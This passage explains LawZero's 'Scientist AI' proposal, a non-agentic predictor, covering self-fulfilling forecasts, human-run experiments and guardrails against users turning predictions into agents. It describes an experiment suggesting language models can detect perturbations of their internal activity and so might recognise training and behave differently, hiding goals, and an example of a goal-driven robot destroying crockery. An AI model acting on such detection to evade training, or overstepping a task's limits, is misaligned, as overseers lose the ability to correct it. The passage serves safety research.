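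The theorem specifies what a robust agent must know but not how it came to know it, so it doesn't show that a system must be an agent to learn about causes. The agent could have run experiments, read about them, or started with the right assumptions. The theorem also implies that if the available data and assumptions can't reveal the causes, neither an agent nor a predictor trained on them will be reliable when circumstances change. An agent that is free to act can collect more data itself, while a predictor has to wait for someone else to do so.

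In the meantime, Scientist AI should report its uncertainty. If it has data from only the hundred evenings and considers the two explanations equally likely, it should put the chance of a good mood after the robot puts music on at 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. That answer is honest but not very informative, and more computing power won't improve it. Bengio and colleagues prove only that the predictor approaches the best answer its data allow, and they must separately assume that the data are informative about causes.

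### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that never acts can still alter events by announcing its predictions. Suppose depositors ask whether there will be a run on their bank. Announcing a 5% chance would keep them calm and make the true chance 5%, while announcing a 99% chance would make them panic and make the true chance 99%, so either forecast would be accurate.

Grading the system on how its forecasts turned out would encourage it to ruin the bank. The average squared error, the usual measure, is about 0.05 for the calm forecast and 0.01 for the alarming one, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict. Consequence invariance rules out this kind of grading, but the system still has to choose a number to announce.

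Bengio and colleagues suggested in their 2025 paper that the system could forecast a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. This prevents it from steering events, but the forecast may become wrong once someone reads it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the owner will miss her tax deadline if she carries on as usual. When she hears this, she starts work that evening and the chance drops to 10%, so the warning helps her even though the forecast is no longer accurate.

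LawZero's more recent proposal is to train the system only on questions of the form "What would the probability be if you announced *q*?", for many different values of *q*. The system then has no announcement to choose. This resembles the repair for biased learners that defines their goal by what would have happened under a default policy. After training, ordinary code looks for an announcement that remains correct once people have heard it:

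*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(announcement = *q*)).

For the bank, both 5% and 99% satisfy the equation, so the code has to choose by a rule that people have written and checked, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. The tax deadline may have no solution. If the owner starts early whenever she hears a figure above 50% and carries on as usual otherwise, every figure the code could announce is wrong. The closest is 50%, which is 30 points too low. Bengio and colleagues would let the code announce the figure with the smallest mismatch. It would be more helpful to tell her both numbers, 80% if she carries on and 10% if she starts tonight.

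All this depends on the system answering the hypothetical questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The difficulty is the same as with the music. For each real question, the system makes only one announcement, so the records never show what a different one would have led to. Alarming forecasts and bank failures will also tend to occur together even if the forecasts have no effect, because a good forecaster predicts trouble for weak banks. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small, harmless situations in which forecasts influence events, and adding the results to the training data. Even a system that never acts would then learn about its own influence from experiments that people run.

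### Experiments that people run

Fornasiere and colleagues state that Scientist AI would neither perform experiments nor want to learn more than it can work out from existing data. Under the 2025 proposal, people could use its predictions to design experiments. If a coin toss decided when to play the owner's music, Scientist AI would predict about eight cheerful evenings in ten under one explanation and five in ten under the other. If the owner chose when to play it, Scientist AI would predict eight in ten under both explanations, so people would know that only the coin-toss trial was worth running.

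The same method partly makes up for the predictor's lack of a motive to ask questions, because the predictor's uncertain answers show where its knowledge has gaps. A short program could list possible questions for the owner and send her the one with the highest value of information. The program would be a simple agent, but people could read its instructions, unlike the goals of a trained network.

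How much slower this would be depends on the experiment. If a drug trial takes two years and people need an extra week to approve the design, the delay is about 1%. Silver and Sutton say something similar of their own agents, that experience in the physical world takes time and may limit how fast AI can improve itself. The delay would be much larger for software, because an agent can run 10,000 tests of a program in a day, and a person who spent a minute approving each would need about 167 hours. Developers in a hurry will be tempted to let the agent approve its own tests.

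For learning values, the delay should usually be small, because most useful experiments take up a person's time anyway. An owner needs the same week to try out a rearranged study whether she or the robot moves the desk. The exception is again something only a machine does, such as tidying around her while she works. Scientist AI could at most predict her reaction and check the plans of a robot that tried it. Its predictions will be weaker for new experiences, because Bengio and colleagues assume that the future follows mechanisms already at work in the past, and she may never have experienced anything similar.

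### When users turn answers into action

A predictor can become part of an agent with very little extra work. A program could use it to find which of a thousand actions is most likely to leave the kitchen surfaces clear by six o'clock, then have a robot carry out that action. If washing up has a 90% chance of success and throwing everything away has a 99% chance, the robot throws the crockery away. Every prediction may be accurate, but the user has rebuilt the robot whose only goal is clear surfaces.

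Bengio and colleagues accept this, and say that their guarantees don't cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They would put the guardrail between the program and the world. It could predict the owner's distress and reject the plan to throw everything away, provided someone has specified that such distress counts as harm. It also has to stay in place, and a user who controls the whole system can remove it.

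LawZero therefore expects to restrict access. Users of the public version could ask only for facts, not how an agent would behave, since someone might otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the system would filter out dangerous questions. Taken literally, the ban on asking about agents would also exclude much of value learning. "What would my mother choose if she could no longer live alone?" is about how somebody would behave, and is a very good reason to consult such a system. LawZero would need a filter that can distinguish such questions from dangerous ones, or would have to leave them to approved users.

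### Tests so far

The published case for Scientist AI consists mainly of arguments and proofs. LawZero's *Research* page describes one experiment, which used existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence it had been processing at the time. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. A model might therefore be able to recognise training by its effects on the model's internal activity and behave differently afterwards, which would make hidden goals harder to rule out.

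Fornasiere and colleagues say they are testing each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for this work. LawZero will need them, because Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people.

They suggest testing whether a trained predictor distinguishes facts from claims by asking it about the same thing in both forms. For values, one could ask how likely it is that the owner likes her aunt's painting, and then how likely she is to tell her aunt that she does. If the predictor answers 8% to both, it has missed her politeness. If it answers 90% to both, it has learned to repeat what people say about their values instead of working out what those values are.
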